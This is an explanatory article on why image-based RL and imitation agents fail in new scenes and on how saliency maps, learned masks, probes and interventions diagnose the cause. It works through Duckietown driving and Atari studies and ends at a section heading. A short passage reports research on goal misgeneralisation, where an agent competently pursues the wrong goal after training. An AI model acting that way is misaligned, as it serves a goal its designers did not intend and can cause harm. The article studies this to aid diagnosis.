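# How vision-based agents fail in new scenes, and what explanations reveal about the cause

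## How agents that act from images are trained, tested in new scenes and explained

A vision-based agent is a computer program that uses images to choose its actions. The images can be frames of a video game or pictures from a camera on a car or a robot arm, and the actions can be button presses, steering angles or movements of a gripper. Nearly all such agents are neural networks, functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers (weights) that a training procedure tunes until the agent scores well. Engineers choose the procedure and the training scenes, but they don't choose what the network learns from those scenes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' inner workings, makes this point about neural networks in general.

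An agent can score almost perfectly in the scene where it trained, then fail when someone moves the camera, repaints a wall or puts the target somewhere else. The cause of the failure is usually not obvious, and the methods for finding it also have flaws.

### Observations, policies and returns

An agent works in a loop. At each step it receives an *observation*, which is an image or a few recent images, sometimes with a written instruction. Its *policy*, a learned function, turns the observation into an action. The world changes, and the agent receives the next observation. An *episode* is one run of this loop from a starting situation to success, failure or a time limit. An observation usually contains less than the full state of the world. A single frame of a tennis game shows the ball's position but not its speed, and a camera on a car does not record what is hidden behind the lorry in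 front.

In *reinforcement learning* the designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what happens at each step, and the agent learns by trial and error. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, normally with later rewards counting a little less:

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to make actions that led to higher returns more likely. If the reward is ten points for touching a coin and nothing otherwise, the return reflects whether and how soon the agent touched the coin, but not which part of the image led it there.

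*Imitation learning* needs no reward function. A person or another program performs the task many times, and the learner trains on the recordings. The simplest version, *behavioural cloning*, trains the learner to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, write the objective as finding the policy $\pi$ that maximises $\sum \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)$ over all recorded pairs of observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$. Robotics relies heavily on this method, including for *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Nearly all recent large robot policies predict a short sequence of actions, called an "action chunk", from each observation. The robot carries out part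 or all of the chunk before the policy uses the next observation.

### Measuring the drop in new scenes

Testing in new scenes means freezing the weights and running the policy somewhere it has never been. The usual summary is the *generalisation gap*: average score in training scenes minus average score in new scenes. In the notation of Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, slightly simplified,

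$$\mathrm{GenGap}(\pi)=R(\pi,\text{training scenes})-R(\pi,\text{new scenes})$$

where $R$ is the policy's expected return, averaged over a collection of scenes. An agent that completes 95% of training episodes and 40% of new ones has a gap of 55 percentage points.

The gap between scores in training scenes and new scenes can be misleading. A policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero because it performs equally badly everywhere. If the new scenes are easier than the training scenes, the gap can also fail to show a real weakness. Kirk and colleagues recommend using the gap to supplement the score in new scenes, which remains the main measure.

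*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets later. In a mild shift, the new scenes come from the same generator as the training scenes, as with unseen levels of the same game. An agent that memorised a handful of training levels can fail even on these new levels. Larger shifts change the scenes systematically.

### Four kinds of shift

Suppose a driving policy has trained in one city, in dry daylight.

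An *appearance* shift, such as dusk, a dirty lens or a repainted kerb, changes how the scene looks but nothing else, so the right action stays the same. Most agents contain an encoder, an early part of the network that condenses the image into a shorter list of numbers (the representation) from which later layers compute the action. If the encoder's output for the repainted scene stays close to its output for the original, the action should stay close too. *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to derive a mathematical bound on the gap between an agent's performance in training and in testing. According to the theory, when agents train in clean scenes and then meet changed colours, backgrounds or camera poses, the distance between the two representations is the most important influence on the gap.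 Experiments on simulated control tasks supported this.

In a *layout* shift, familiar parts are arranged in a new way. For example, the junctions may be those of another city, a wall may have moved, or a cup may be on the other side of the table. This changes the right action, so a policy that has in effect memorised a route will fail even if it recognises every object along the way.

A *broken correlation between cues* is harder to spot, because every element of the scene is familiar but two that occurred together in training no longer do. If every left turn in the training data happened at a junction with a petrol station, a left turn without one is a new combination of familiar elements. Testing agents on such combinations is the natural way to expose a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right action in training but not in new scenes.

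A *dynamics* shift changes what actions do. On ice, the same turn of the wheel produces a different path. The image may still look entirely normal, and then a policy that uses only the current frame cannot adjust before the car slides.

Real scenes rarely change in only one way. Snow whitens the road and also makes it slippery, so a crash in snow does not show which change caused it. Much of the evidence therefore comes from simulators and games, where an experimenter can alter one property and hold the rest fixed. Among 55 test environments, Kirk and colleagues counted 42 that vary the state of the world (roughly, layout), 29 that vary the observation (appearance) and only 19 that vary the dynamics. Variations in state and observation are often easier to build.

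A low score in any of these tests can result from two kinds of failure. In a *capability failure*, the agent no longer acts competently in the new scene; a car might weave, stop or hit a wall. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the agent acts competently but pursues the wrong goal, like a car that drives well but goes to the wrong address. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) formally defines goal misgeneralisation in terms of how goal-directed the behaviour looks. It suggests that this failure may be the more dangerous one, since a capable agent with the wrong goal can do damage that an incompetent agent could not. Telling the two apart requires watching the episodes or measuring where the agent went, because both can produce the same low return.

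### Why a good training score cannot rule out a shortcut

For example, an agent might be trained to fetch a coin in a game where the coin lies at the right-hand end of 98 of the 100 training levels. An agent that heads for the coin succeeds in all 100 levels, while one that ignores the coin and heads for the right-hand end succeeds in 98. If the coin is at the right-hand end in only half of the new levels, the first agent still scores 100% but the second scores 50%, so the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 50. If the coin is at the right-hand end in every training level, both agents earn the same training score, and nothing in the data favours the intended rule over the wrong one.

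Holding back some levels for testing does not help much if they come from the same source as the training levels. If the cues agree in 98% of levels, the chance that they agree in all 20 levels of a test is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. The test would then contain no level in which the shortcut could fail.

An agent can score 98% while relying on a shortcut, but that does not mean it will learn to rely on one. It loses reward when it goes the wrong way in the two exceptional levels, which gives it a training signal against the shortcut. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels of a real game of this type, the agent pursued the coin far more reliably in new levels. Which rule an agent learns also depends on how easy each is to learn, and Langosco and colleagues expect agents to follow the wrong cue most often when it is the simpler one.

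In robot data the correlations tend to come from how people collect it. Large robot datasets are collections of smaller ones, each with its own camera positions and its own tasks. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, measure how tightly such a collection ties a relevant factor $u$ (the object and the instruction, say) to an irrelevant factor $v$ (the camera's viewpoint). For two equally large sub-datasets that share neither viewpoints nor tasks, the normalised mutual information between the factors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if either determines the other, comes out as

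$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ adds up the variety (entropy, in bits) of both factors inside both sub-datasets. With a single viewpoint and a single task in each, $C=0$ and the measure is 1: the viewpoint alone is enough to predict the task, and a policy can do perfectly in training without using the instruction. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, $C=8$ and the measure falls to a third.

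The formula assumes that the factors vary independently within each sub-dataset, which is only roughly true of real collections. Its prediction still held in the extreme case, where each sub-dataset has one viewpoint and one task. Xing and colleagues further trained π0, a VLA, on two such sub-datasets. When they tested each task from the other task's viewpoint, the robot arm succeeded 20% of the time. This rose to 75% after they added demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints.

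### How small errors accumulate

Each action an agent takes affects what it observes next, so a mistake can change its later inputs, whereas an image classifier's error on one photograph has no effect on the next photograph it receives.

Suppose a policy makes an error on 1% of steps, independently of earlier steps. Then about 37% of 100-step episodes will be free of errors, since $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$. This figure would be about 90% at an error rate of 0.1%, and 13% at an error rate of 2%.

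The damage an error does depends on whether the agent can recover. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) considers an agent that never recovers. With an error rate $\varepsilon$ and episodes of $H$ steps, the first error falls at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and spoils the $H-t+1$ steps from there to the end. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $H=100$, this gives an average of about 37 spoiled steps per episode, rather than the one that a 1% error rate might suggest. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a similar general bound. A policy that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ on the demonstrator's own observations can make as many as $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps.

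The reason is a distribution shift that the agent itself causes. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes how a small error moves the robot into a state that the demonstrations hardly cover, so the policy has to act on an unfamiliar image and is more likely to make another error. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when actions are continuous, the errors of a smooth, deterministic policy that learns only from demonstrations can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even in a system where disturbances would die out on their own. With discrete actions, the growth is at most polynomial.

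Several methods can limit accumulating error. In DAgger, Ross and colleagues let the learner act, ask the expert for the correct action in the situations the learner reaches, and add the answers to the training data. Simchowitz and colleagues show that sufficiently spread-out demonstrations also limit the error, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) combines more exploratory data with action chunks. In experiments by Lazzati and colleagues, chunks reduced accumulating error, but on one large set of simulated tasks, a policy that predicted single actions from a slightly old observation did just as well.

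An agent's score can collapse in a new scene after a fairly small change in what the network computes from each image. If a new background raises the error rate per step from 0.1% to 1%, and the agent cannot recover from errors, the share of 100-step episodes it completes falls from 90% to 37%. The best place to look for the cause is around the first wrong action, because by the end of a failed episode the agent is often facing views on which any policy with the same training would fail.

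### Families of explanation

*Attribution* is any method that assigns shares of an output to parts of the input or of the network. When those parts are regions of an image, the result is a *saliency map*, a heatmap of how much each region affects the network's output. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to the scene, the image or the network, made to see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Explanations are judged by their *faithfulness*, which is how well they match what determines the agent's behaviour, and an explanation that seems plausible to a person can still be unfaithful.

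*Gradient saliency* measures how one chosen output, such as the score for "turn left", responds to a tiny change in each pixel of an image. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which studies image classifiers, approximates the network near an image $I_0$ by a linear function, $S(I)\approx w^{\top}I+b$, where $w=\partial S/\partial I$ is the derivative of the score with respect to the pixels at $I_0$. The heatmap shows the size of each pixel's entry in $w$. The method takes very little computation, because a single backward pass through the network, the same kind used in training, yields the whole map. The map shows local sensitivity, meaning which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. It does not show what would happen if an object disappeared, because that is a large change and the linear approximation holds only close to the original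 image.

*Perturbation saliency* makes a bigger change. Blur one patch of the image, run the network again and measure how far the output moves. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, score the location $(i,j)$ in a game frame $I$ as

$$S(i,j)=\tfrac12\lVert \pi_u(I)-\pi_u(I'_{ij})\rVert^2$$

where $\pi_u$ is the list of raw action scores and $I'_{ij}$ is the frame with a soft blur around that location. Doing this at every fifth pixel of an 80-by-80 frame takes 256 runs of the network. They prefer a blur to a grey square because a square adds edges of its own, whereas a blur only makes it less certain where, say, the ball is. They also tried the method on a case with a known answer. Some agents learned to copy an expert player from frames in which a few pixels at the top encoded the expert's most probable action; for control agents the same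 pixels were random. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart from their play, but the maps lit up on the hint pixels for the agents that had a use for them. So a perturbation map can expose a shortcut that behaviour conceals. It can also miss one: if either of two cues is enough for the action, blurring them one at a time may change nothing. And a blurred frame is a picture the game would never produce, one of the reasons why Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, would use saliency maps to suggest hypotheses and then test those by changing the game itself.

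*Learned masks* are produced by a second network. In *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), this network takes in the same image as the agent and outputs a mask with one number per pixel. Multiplying the image by the mask darkens some regions, and the agent acts on the result. Methods of this type commonly train the second network to darken as much of the image as possible while keeping the agent's action the same. The regions that stay bright are then enough, or nearly enough, to produce the action, but other regions may be enough too. If an agent can act on either of two cues, the mask may keep one and hide the other. The mask also reflects any errors the second network makes.

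A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a given fact from a network's activations, the numbers that its layers compute for a particular input. To build one, a researcher runs the agent's network on many images for which the fact is known, such as whether the coin is to the left, and stores the activations of one layer. The researcher then trains a simple classifier to predict the fact from those activations and measures its accuracy on other images. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists reasons why high accuracy may mean little. Even networks with random weights produce activations from which a probe can recover a good deal of information. A powerful probe may also memorise its training set. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real fact. A probe that reaches 88% on the real fact and 80% on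 random labels gets most of its accuracy from memorisation. Simple linear probes tend to do better on this check than more complex ones.

Researchers can intervene inside the network by *replacing activations* with those from another input, which many call activation patching. They use two images that differ in one respect, such as whether a coin is on the left or the right. They run the network on the left-coin image and store its activations. Then they run it on the right-coin image, overwrite the activations at one layer or unit with the stored ones, and let the remaining layers compute an action. If the action switches from right to left, the information at that spot affects what the agent does. If it doesn't switch, the network may not use that spot, or it may hold a second copy of the same information elsewhere. Mixing two runs can also produce an internal state that no real image would,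 a problem similar to that of the blurred frames in perturbation saliency.

### Information that is present and information that is used

Information is *present* in a network if a probe can recover it from the activations. The network *uses* the information if changing it would change the output. An agent that runs past a coin to the right-hand wall may well have the coin's position in its activations, because the coin was in the image and nothing in training forced the network to discard it. A probe could recover that position with high accuracy even if the agent's action depended entirely on the wall.

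The probe cannot detect this, because its training never involves the agent's output. Belinkov calls this disconnect a main limitation of the method, and it remains one. *What do your logits know?* (2026) repeats that probing measures whether information is available and leaves open whether it is causally used, and Barez and colleagues make the same distinction. In one direct demonstration that Belinkov describes, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained language models on data in which a certain property had the same value in every example and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. Probe results can still be some evidence of use, however. Lovering and colleagues, whom Belinkov also cites, found that the more easily a property could be extracted, the more the model's predictions tended to be consistent with it.

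Showing that the agent uses the coin's position requires an intervention, either in the scene (moving the coin and seeing where the agent goes) or in the network's activations. The right fix depends on why the agent fails. If the network doesn't encode the coin's position, the agent has a perception problem, which a better encoder or more varied images may fix. If the network encodes the position but the agent still runs past the coin, better vision won't help, and training on scenes where the coin is away from the wall is more promising.

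## A simulated car that fails on unfamiliar roads

In 2020, researchers led by Wenjie Shi trained a simulated car to follow a lane on one loop of road in Duckietown, a simulator of small self-driving robots in a model town. When they tested the car on other roads, it drove badly on some of them. *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* attributes this to *attention shift*, the researchers' term for when the agent stops relying on the lane markings and starts relying on scenery. Their evidence is a mask drawn by a network that had trained on the same single loop as the car.

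In *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) set up the driving task in the same simulator. The policy receives a colour image of 120 by 160 pixels from a single camera and outputs a forward velocity and a steering angle. The reward rises with speed and with driving on the right side of the lane, and falls when the car hits an obstacle or strays onto the grass.

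The code that accompanies the 2020 work, shiwj16's *SSINet*, includes ten test maps. Five are different road layouts (the plain training loop, a loop with an extra corner, one with a U-turn, one with an S-turn, and a zigzag), and the other five are versions of the same layouts labelled "fill". Nine of the ten maps were new to the agent.

### How SSINet makes a mask

SSINet, short for "self-supervised interpretable network", needs a trained agent but no human labels. Shi and colleagues first train the agent with reinforcement learning, using a common algorithm called PPO in the main experiment. They then freeze its weights, let it drive, and store 50,000 images, each with the action the agent took on seeing it.

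The mask network has two halves. Its encoder is the agent's own and stays frozen, so the mask network starts from the same internal representation of the image as the agent does. Only the second half, the decoder, learns. It expands the representation back into a mask the size of the image, with values between 0 and 1. SSINet then compares the frozen agent's action on the masked image with the stored one. In outline, training minimises

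$$L=\sum_i\Big[D\big(\pi(s_i\odot m_i),\,a_i\big)+\alpha\,\lVert m_i\rVert_1\Big]$$

where $s_i$ is an image, $a_i$ the stored action, $m_i$ the mask, $\odot$ pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $D$ a distance between actions. The term $\lVert m_i\rVert_1$ adds up the mask's brightness, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily brightness counts. Without it, the decoder could leave every pixel bright and match every action perfectly.

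The loss penalizes both mismatch and mask size, so the mask with the lowest loss may not be the one that matches the agent best. Suppose $\alpha=0.02$ and mask size means average brightness. A mask with a mismatch of 0.010 and an average brightness of 0.30 has a loss of 0.016. A second mask has a higher mismatch of 0.014 but an average brightness of only 0.05, which gives it a lower loss of 0.015, so training would select it over the first. How much of the scene appears to matter to the agent therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of $\alpha$.

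Darkening also changes the image, because a pixel multiplied by zero turns black, and black may mean something to the agent. Shi and colleagues had to recolour the Atari game *Tennis* for this reason. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, later measured the effect in *Super Mario Bros* with a learned mask of their own. They restored pixels in order of importance and tracked how quickly the probability of the agent's original action recovered. The score was 67.5% when hidden pixels matched the game's background colour and 51.7% when they turned black.

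### Attention shift at a corner

On the training loop, the masks mostly kept the lane markings. At an unfamiliar corner beside grass and a lake, their bright regions moved onto the scenery. Shi and colleagues concluded that the agent had missed the features that matter there and had steered by things unrelated to the task. Duckietown's *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Visual Policies* presents the method as an aid to diagnosing such failures.

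Yang and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2020 paper, found the same pattern with a different mask. In a zigzag turn absent from the agent's training, their mask highlighted the grassland. They add that such shifts can accumulate, which is plausible because one steering error puts more grass in front of the camera.

A bright patch of grass at a corner has at least two possible explanations, however. The grass may have changed what the agent did, as diagnosed. Or the agent may have failed because it had never learned to take such a corner, and the decoder may have produced a poor mask because the image was unlike any in its 50,000 pairs. The new maps change the layout as well as the view, so a crash alone does not show which explanation is right. If the "fill" maps differ from their partners only in what lies beside the road, as the name suggests, comparing the agent's return on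 the two versions of one layout would isolate the effect of scenery without a mask.

A few frames are also a small sample. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers usually make saliency maps for one game-playing or similar agent in a few situations, then interpret them by eye. Shi and colleagues went further by trying to score their masks.

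### Scoring a mask

To score a mask, someone first has to decide which pixels ought to matter. Shi and colleagues marked the "true" features by hand, and in Duckietown these included the lines on the road. The *feature overlapping rate* (FOR) is the share of those relevant pixels that the mask keeps, and the *background elimination rate* (BER) is the share of all other pixels that it removes:

$$\mathrm{FOR}=\frac{\text{relevant pixels kept}}{\text{all relevant pixels}},\qquad \mathrm{BER}=1-\frac{\text{background pixels kept}}{\text{all background pixels}}$$

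If an image has 100 relevant pixels and 900 background pixels, a mask that keeps 90 of the relevant pixels and 300 of the background pixels has a FOR of 0.90 and a BER of $1-300/900\approx0.67$. The product of the two scores is 0.60. Neither score means much alone, because a completely black mask has a perfect BER and a FOR of zero, while a completely bright one has the reverse.

The researchers then tested whether these scores were related to how well the car drove. They measured FOR and BER on ten images from the training map and compared them with the return on four maps, using $R^2$, the share of the variation in return explained by a straight-line fit. For the product of FOR and BER, $R^2$ was between 0.50 and 0.76, or correlations of about 0.7 to 0.87. For BER alone, it stayed below 0.09. The F1 score, a standard measure of overlap between two regions, also barely correlated with return.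 In the worked example, F1 is only 0.37 because 300 of the 390 pixels that the mask keeps are background.

The $R^2$ of 0.76 shows that this agent drives better on images filtered by masks that keep the hand-marked features and remove the rest. It is not good evidence that attention to the wrong pixels causes bad driving, because the agent was the same throughout. Shi and colleagues got their range of FOR and BER values by changing $\alpha$, the penalty on the mask's size, and training a new mask each time. Retraining the explainer doesn't change how an unmasked agent drives, so the returns that varied must be those of the agent driving on masked images. The correlation also can't show that the agent's own attention was worse on the maps where it failed, because the scores come from images of the map where it succeeded.

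The product is also odd as an explanatory score. A fully bright mask gets zero, the lowest possible score, but doesn't change the agent's behavior, so the agent still drives well with it on the training loop.

Comparing different agents is closer to what the diagnosis needs. Shi and colleagues applied SSINet to agents they had trained with three reinforcement learning algorithms (PPO, SAC and TD3) using the same network architecture, and to PPO agents with five different architectures. They used the masks to explain why some agents drive better than others. But the three algorithms give only three cases, and they differ in far more than where the agent attends. The example commands in the published code also use a different batch size for each algorithm, and train the TD3 agent on the loop with the extra corner instead of the plain loop. If the published comparison used those settings, the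 TD3 agent learned on a different road from the other two.

### When the masked agent drives better

Shi and colleagues also let the agent drive the ten maps using only masked images. It scored higher than the original agent on every map but one.

This is the study's strongest evidence that background pixels do harm. Only the agent's input changed between the two conditions, so the evidence comes from an intervention rather than from interpreting a heatmap. Something in the darkened regions, or in their contrast with the rest of the image, had been making the agent drive worse. Darkening equally large regions elsewhere in the image would be a useful control, because it would separate the effect of removing particular scenery from the effect of a darker image.

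The same result also casts doubt on the mask as an explanation of the failure. SSINet trains the decoder so that the agent acts the same on the masked image as on the full one. If this held on a new map, the masked agent would take the same wrong turns and end with the same low return. It drove better, so at least some of its actions differed from the original agent's. On those frames, the bright pixels led to a different and often better action, so they cannot show why the original agent went wrong.

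An average return over whole episodes doesn't show which frames those were. At the corner by the lake, the mask may have reproduced the agent's wrong action. One could check by comparing the action under the mask with the original action, frame by frame on each new map, and using only the masks that reproduce the original.

### Matching the reward instead of the action

Yang and colleagues object to matching actions at all. They argue that steering left by 0.12 and by 0.15 may both avoid an oncoming car and earn the same reward, so a mask that has to reproduce 0.12 exactly will include details that don't affect the outcome. Their method, RL-in-RL ("RL interpreting RL"), searches for the pixels that the agent needs to earn the same reward.

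The simulator provides no gradient of its reward with respect to the agent's action, so the mask network cannot learn by ordinary gradient descent through the reward. Yang and colleagues train the network by reinforcement learning instead. From a given state, the simulator computes the reward $r$ for the agent's normal action and the reward $r'$ for its action on the masked image. The mask network receives $-(r-r')^2$ as its reward, along with a penalty for bright pixels. The simulator resets so that both actions start from the same state. A longer version compares the rewards over several steps, and they show results for ten.

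In Duckietown, the two principles gave different masks. Action matching highlighted the left white line, the yellow line in the middle and the right white line. Reward matching highlighted the right white line, and the left one only when no other line was in view. Yang and colleagues then erased one line at a time and measured the agent's average return over 100 random seeds. The return stayed about the same without the yellow line, fell slightly without the left white line, and fell sharply without the right one.

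Shi and colleagues had marked the yellow line as a true feature, so FOR gave masks credit for keeping it, even though a very similar agent could drive almost as well without it. People had chosen the three lines because together they make up a lane, but the lane in Duckietown has a constant width, so the right-hand line is enough to locate the other two.

Yang and colleagues seem to go too far in calling the attention to the yellow line "redundant", and in one place even "fake", because their own measurements suggest that the line affects what the agent does. When they erased it, the agent's actions on masked and unmasked images differed more, and when they painted two extra yellow lines on the road, the actions differed less. They interpret this to mean that the line helps the agent fix its position precisely and so repeat the same action. A cue can influence steering without influencing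 the return, at least on a road where small differences in steering aren't penalized.

Yang and colleagues also trained a new agent on a road without a yellow line. An action-matching mask still highlighted the line when it appeared in the image. The mask could be right, because an agent can react to things that were absent from its training, and a network that learned to follow white lines may well respond to a yellow one. Yang and colleagues instead take the result as proof that the mask is wrong, since the agent's decisions "obviously" have nothing to do with a line it has never seen. Adding the line and recording whether the steering changes would show whether the mask was right.

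Neither principle is enough alone for investigating a crash on a new road. Reward matching gives a good idea of what the agent needs on the roads where the mask was trained, but it could hide the cause of the crash, because a cue that nudges the steering harmlessly on a gentle loop could push the car off a zigzag road. Yang and colleagues suggest that the two principles complement each other, with action matching helping people predict what an agent will do and reward matching marking out something like a safety boundary. Reward matching also needs a reward function and the ability to return to exactly the same state, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible on a real road.

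### Explainers outside their training distribution

In the published code, the example command for training the mask collects its 50,000 pairs on "loop_empty", the same plain loop where the PPO agent learned to drive. If the decoder was trained this way, images of a zigzag beside a lake were outside both its training data and the agent's. The two networks also share an encoder, so if the encoder represents the new scene badly, the agent's action and the mask meant to explain it are likely to both be wrong.

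Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, describe a general problem with masks that help an agent ignore irrelevant pixels: a neural network computes the mask, and its behaviour on unseen images is unknown. In one example from the video game *Dodgeball*, their pixel mask on a training level mostly kept the area around the agent and dropped distant enemies. On a new level, it kept some of that area but also other regions with no apparent meaning. This mask was part of the agent itself, and the result was again judged by eye, but a similar breakdown could have produced a bright patch of grass in Duckietown.

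Measurements on other kinds of network suggest that the problem is general. In *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) studied classifiers that identify animals in camera-trap photographs. They tested each classifier on photographs from a location it had not trained on and explained its outputs with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based saliency method. With ordinary training, a score for the explanations' fidelity to the classifier fell from 0.778 at familiar locations to 0.584 at new ones. The score also fell with two training methods designed to cope with new locations, from 0.742 to 0.597 with one and from 0.612 to 0.520 with the other. Some maps highlighted tree branches even when the classifier named the right animal. Grad-CAM has no decoder of its own that could fail on unfamiliar images, so retraining the explainer would not remove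 every problem of this kind.

The errors of an explainer that learns from data can grow steadily with the size of the shift. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows this in a two-layer toy network. Its explainer is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe another network's activations as combinations of a few recurring features. After training the explainer on familiar inputs, the researchers gradually rotated and rescaled the input distribution. The explainer became less faithful at every stage, while a version that adapted to the new inputs stayed close to its original level. A toy network is very different from a driving policy, but it let the researchers control the shift exactly.

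A bad explanation may also look like a good one. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) compares saliency maps for the same picture of clothing from two image classifiers, one trained on clothing pictures and the other on general photographs. The maps looked alike, although they ranked the pixels very differently.

There are two fairly direct ways to test the diagnosis for the car. One is to collect images and actions from the failing agent on the new map, train a fresh decoder on part of them, and examine its masks on the rest. If these masks reproduce the agent's wrong turns and the grass is still bright, the diagnosis becomes much more credible. The other is to repaint the grass instead of using masks, as Atrey and colleagues changed Atari games to test saliency claims about agents.

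### Later masks

Much of the later work has improved the masks without testing them under shift. *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by four of the six SSINet authors, replaced isolated image-action pairs with whole sequences. It used 10,000 episodes of 64 steps from agents playing Atari games, and trained the mask to keep the accumulated error over an episode small. In a driving game, the masks kept other cars in the last two of the four frames that the agent receives, which makes sense if the agent judges motion from the difference between frames. Single-step masks preserved the agent's average return equally well, but the agent's behaviour stayed closer to the original under the sequence-trained masks. Comparing behaviour is a better check than comparing return alone, because two agents can earn the same return while driving differently.

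Learned masks tend to hide one of two cues when either is sufficient for the agent's action. To address this, VisionMask, a method from Zuo and colleagues, also feeds the agent the opposite image, with the important pixels hidden and the rest visible, and trains the mask so that this image leaves the agent with no preference among its actions. A second cue left outside the mask would give the agent a preference, so training pushes the mask to include it. On *Super Mario Bros*, the agent chose its original action on 95.9% of frames masked by VisionMask, against 92.2% for an earlier learned mask and 16.9% for a perturbation map from the method of Greydanus and colleagues, which was not designed to be used as a mask. The test frames came from the same collection of play as the training frames, so the 95.9% is weak evidence of how well VisionMask would work on a new level. More than 89% of the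 63 people in a user study found the maps helpful, but people can also find an unfaithful map helpful.

Other researchers build the mask into the agent and train the two together. *MaDi* (2023) adds a small network that dims irrelevant pixels before the rest of the agent receives them, and *DeGuV* (2025) does something similar for robot manipulation. With this design, there is no unmasked original to compare the masked agent with. But the network that computes the mask still receives the whole image, so a patch of grass that it dims to black can change which other pixels stay bright, and so change the action.

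Horsch and colleagues try to limit this. Their agent divides the image into regions and determines, for each pair, whether one may influence the other. In the first layer, the result depends only on those two regions, so new scenery elsewhere in the image cannot change it. For each of several video games, they trained agents on 200 levels and tested them on 100 others. The table shows average returns for two of the games.

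| Agent | *Dodgeball*, training levels | *Dodgeball*, new levels | *Maze*, training levels | *Maze*, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 5.33 | 3.85 | 5.78 | 4.88 |
| Pixel mask, as in MaDi | 6.81 | 4.86 | 6.34 | 4.49 |
| Mask on pairs of regions | 13.24 | 10.95 | 9.77 | 5.41 |

In *Maze*, the pixel mask helped on training levels and hurt on new ones, as expected if the mask does not generalise, though the differences are about the size of the statistical error. The mask on pairs of regions gave the best scores on new levels of both games. However, most of its advantage in *Dodgeball* also appeared on the training levels, and its generalisation gap in *Maze* was the largest of the three, at 4.36 points. The evidence that this mask produces a better agent is therefore stronger than the evidence that the mask itself works in new scenes.

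*TaskSense* (2026) tests a learned mask more severely, using a simulated running cheetah and a new background image at every step. The agent's attention stayed on the cheetah's legs. When the researchers removed the part of training that teaches the network to infer actions from its observations, the attention spread across the image.

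## Atari agents: testing what saliency maps seem to show

Repainting the grass beside the Duckietown road would show whether the grass misled the car. In 2020, Atrey and colleagues published tests of this kind on agents that play Atari 2600 video games, a standard test bed for reinforcement learning.

### 46 claims and three experiments

They first surveyed 90 papers to see how other researchers had used saliency maps, and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. All 46 treated a bright region as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. In a typical claim, about the racing game *Enduro*, other researchers noted that the bright region moved from the cars to the mileage counter when 13 cars remained to be overtaken, and wrote that "the agent celebrates in advance".

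Atrey and colleagues also object that some claims are impossible to refute. Their example is an agent in the submarine game *Seaquest* that supposedly mistook a diver for an enemy and shot at it. That seems a little harsh, since one could replace the diver with a real enemy and see whether the agent fires in the same way. But the original claim doesn't mention any such test, and they propose a template that would force researchers to be specific:

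$$\{\text{concepts } X\}\text{ are salient}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{agent has learned }\{\text{representation } R\}\text{ resulting in }\{\text{behaviour } B\}$$

Each slot gives an experimenter something to change or measure. Which change to make matters too, and they distinguish three kinds:

- A *distortion* alters pixels but leaves the state of the game alone. Blurring a patch to compute a saliency map is a distortion.
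- A *semantics-preserving* intervention alters the state of the game but keeps the concept in question intact, as when the whole scene is a mirror image of the original.
- A *fat-hand* intervention alters the concept as well, by accident. Teleporting the player to a new position can do this.

They recommend semantics-preserving changes for claims about concepts such as "tunnel" or "enemy". They used Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games with adjustable state, so that the game itself drew every altered frame.

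### A tunnel, a score and five enemies

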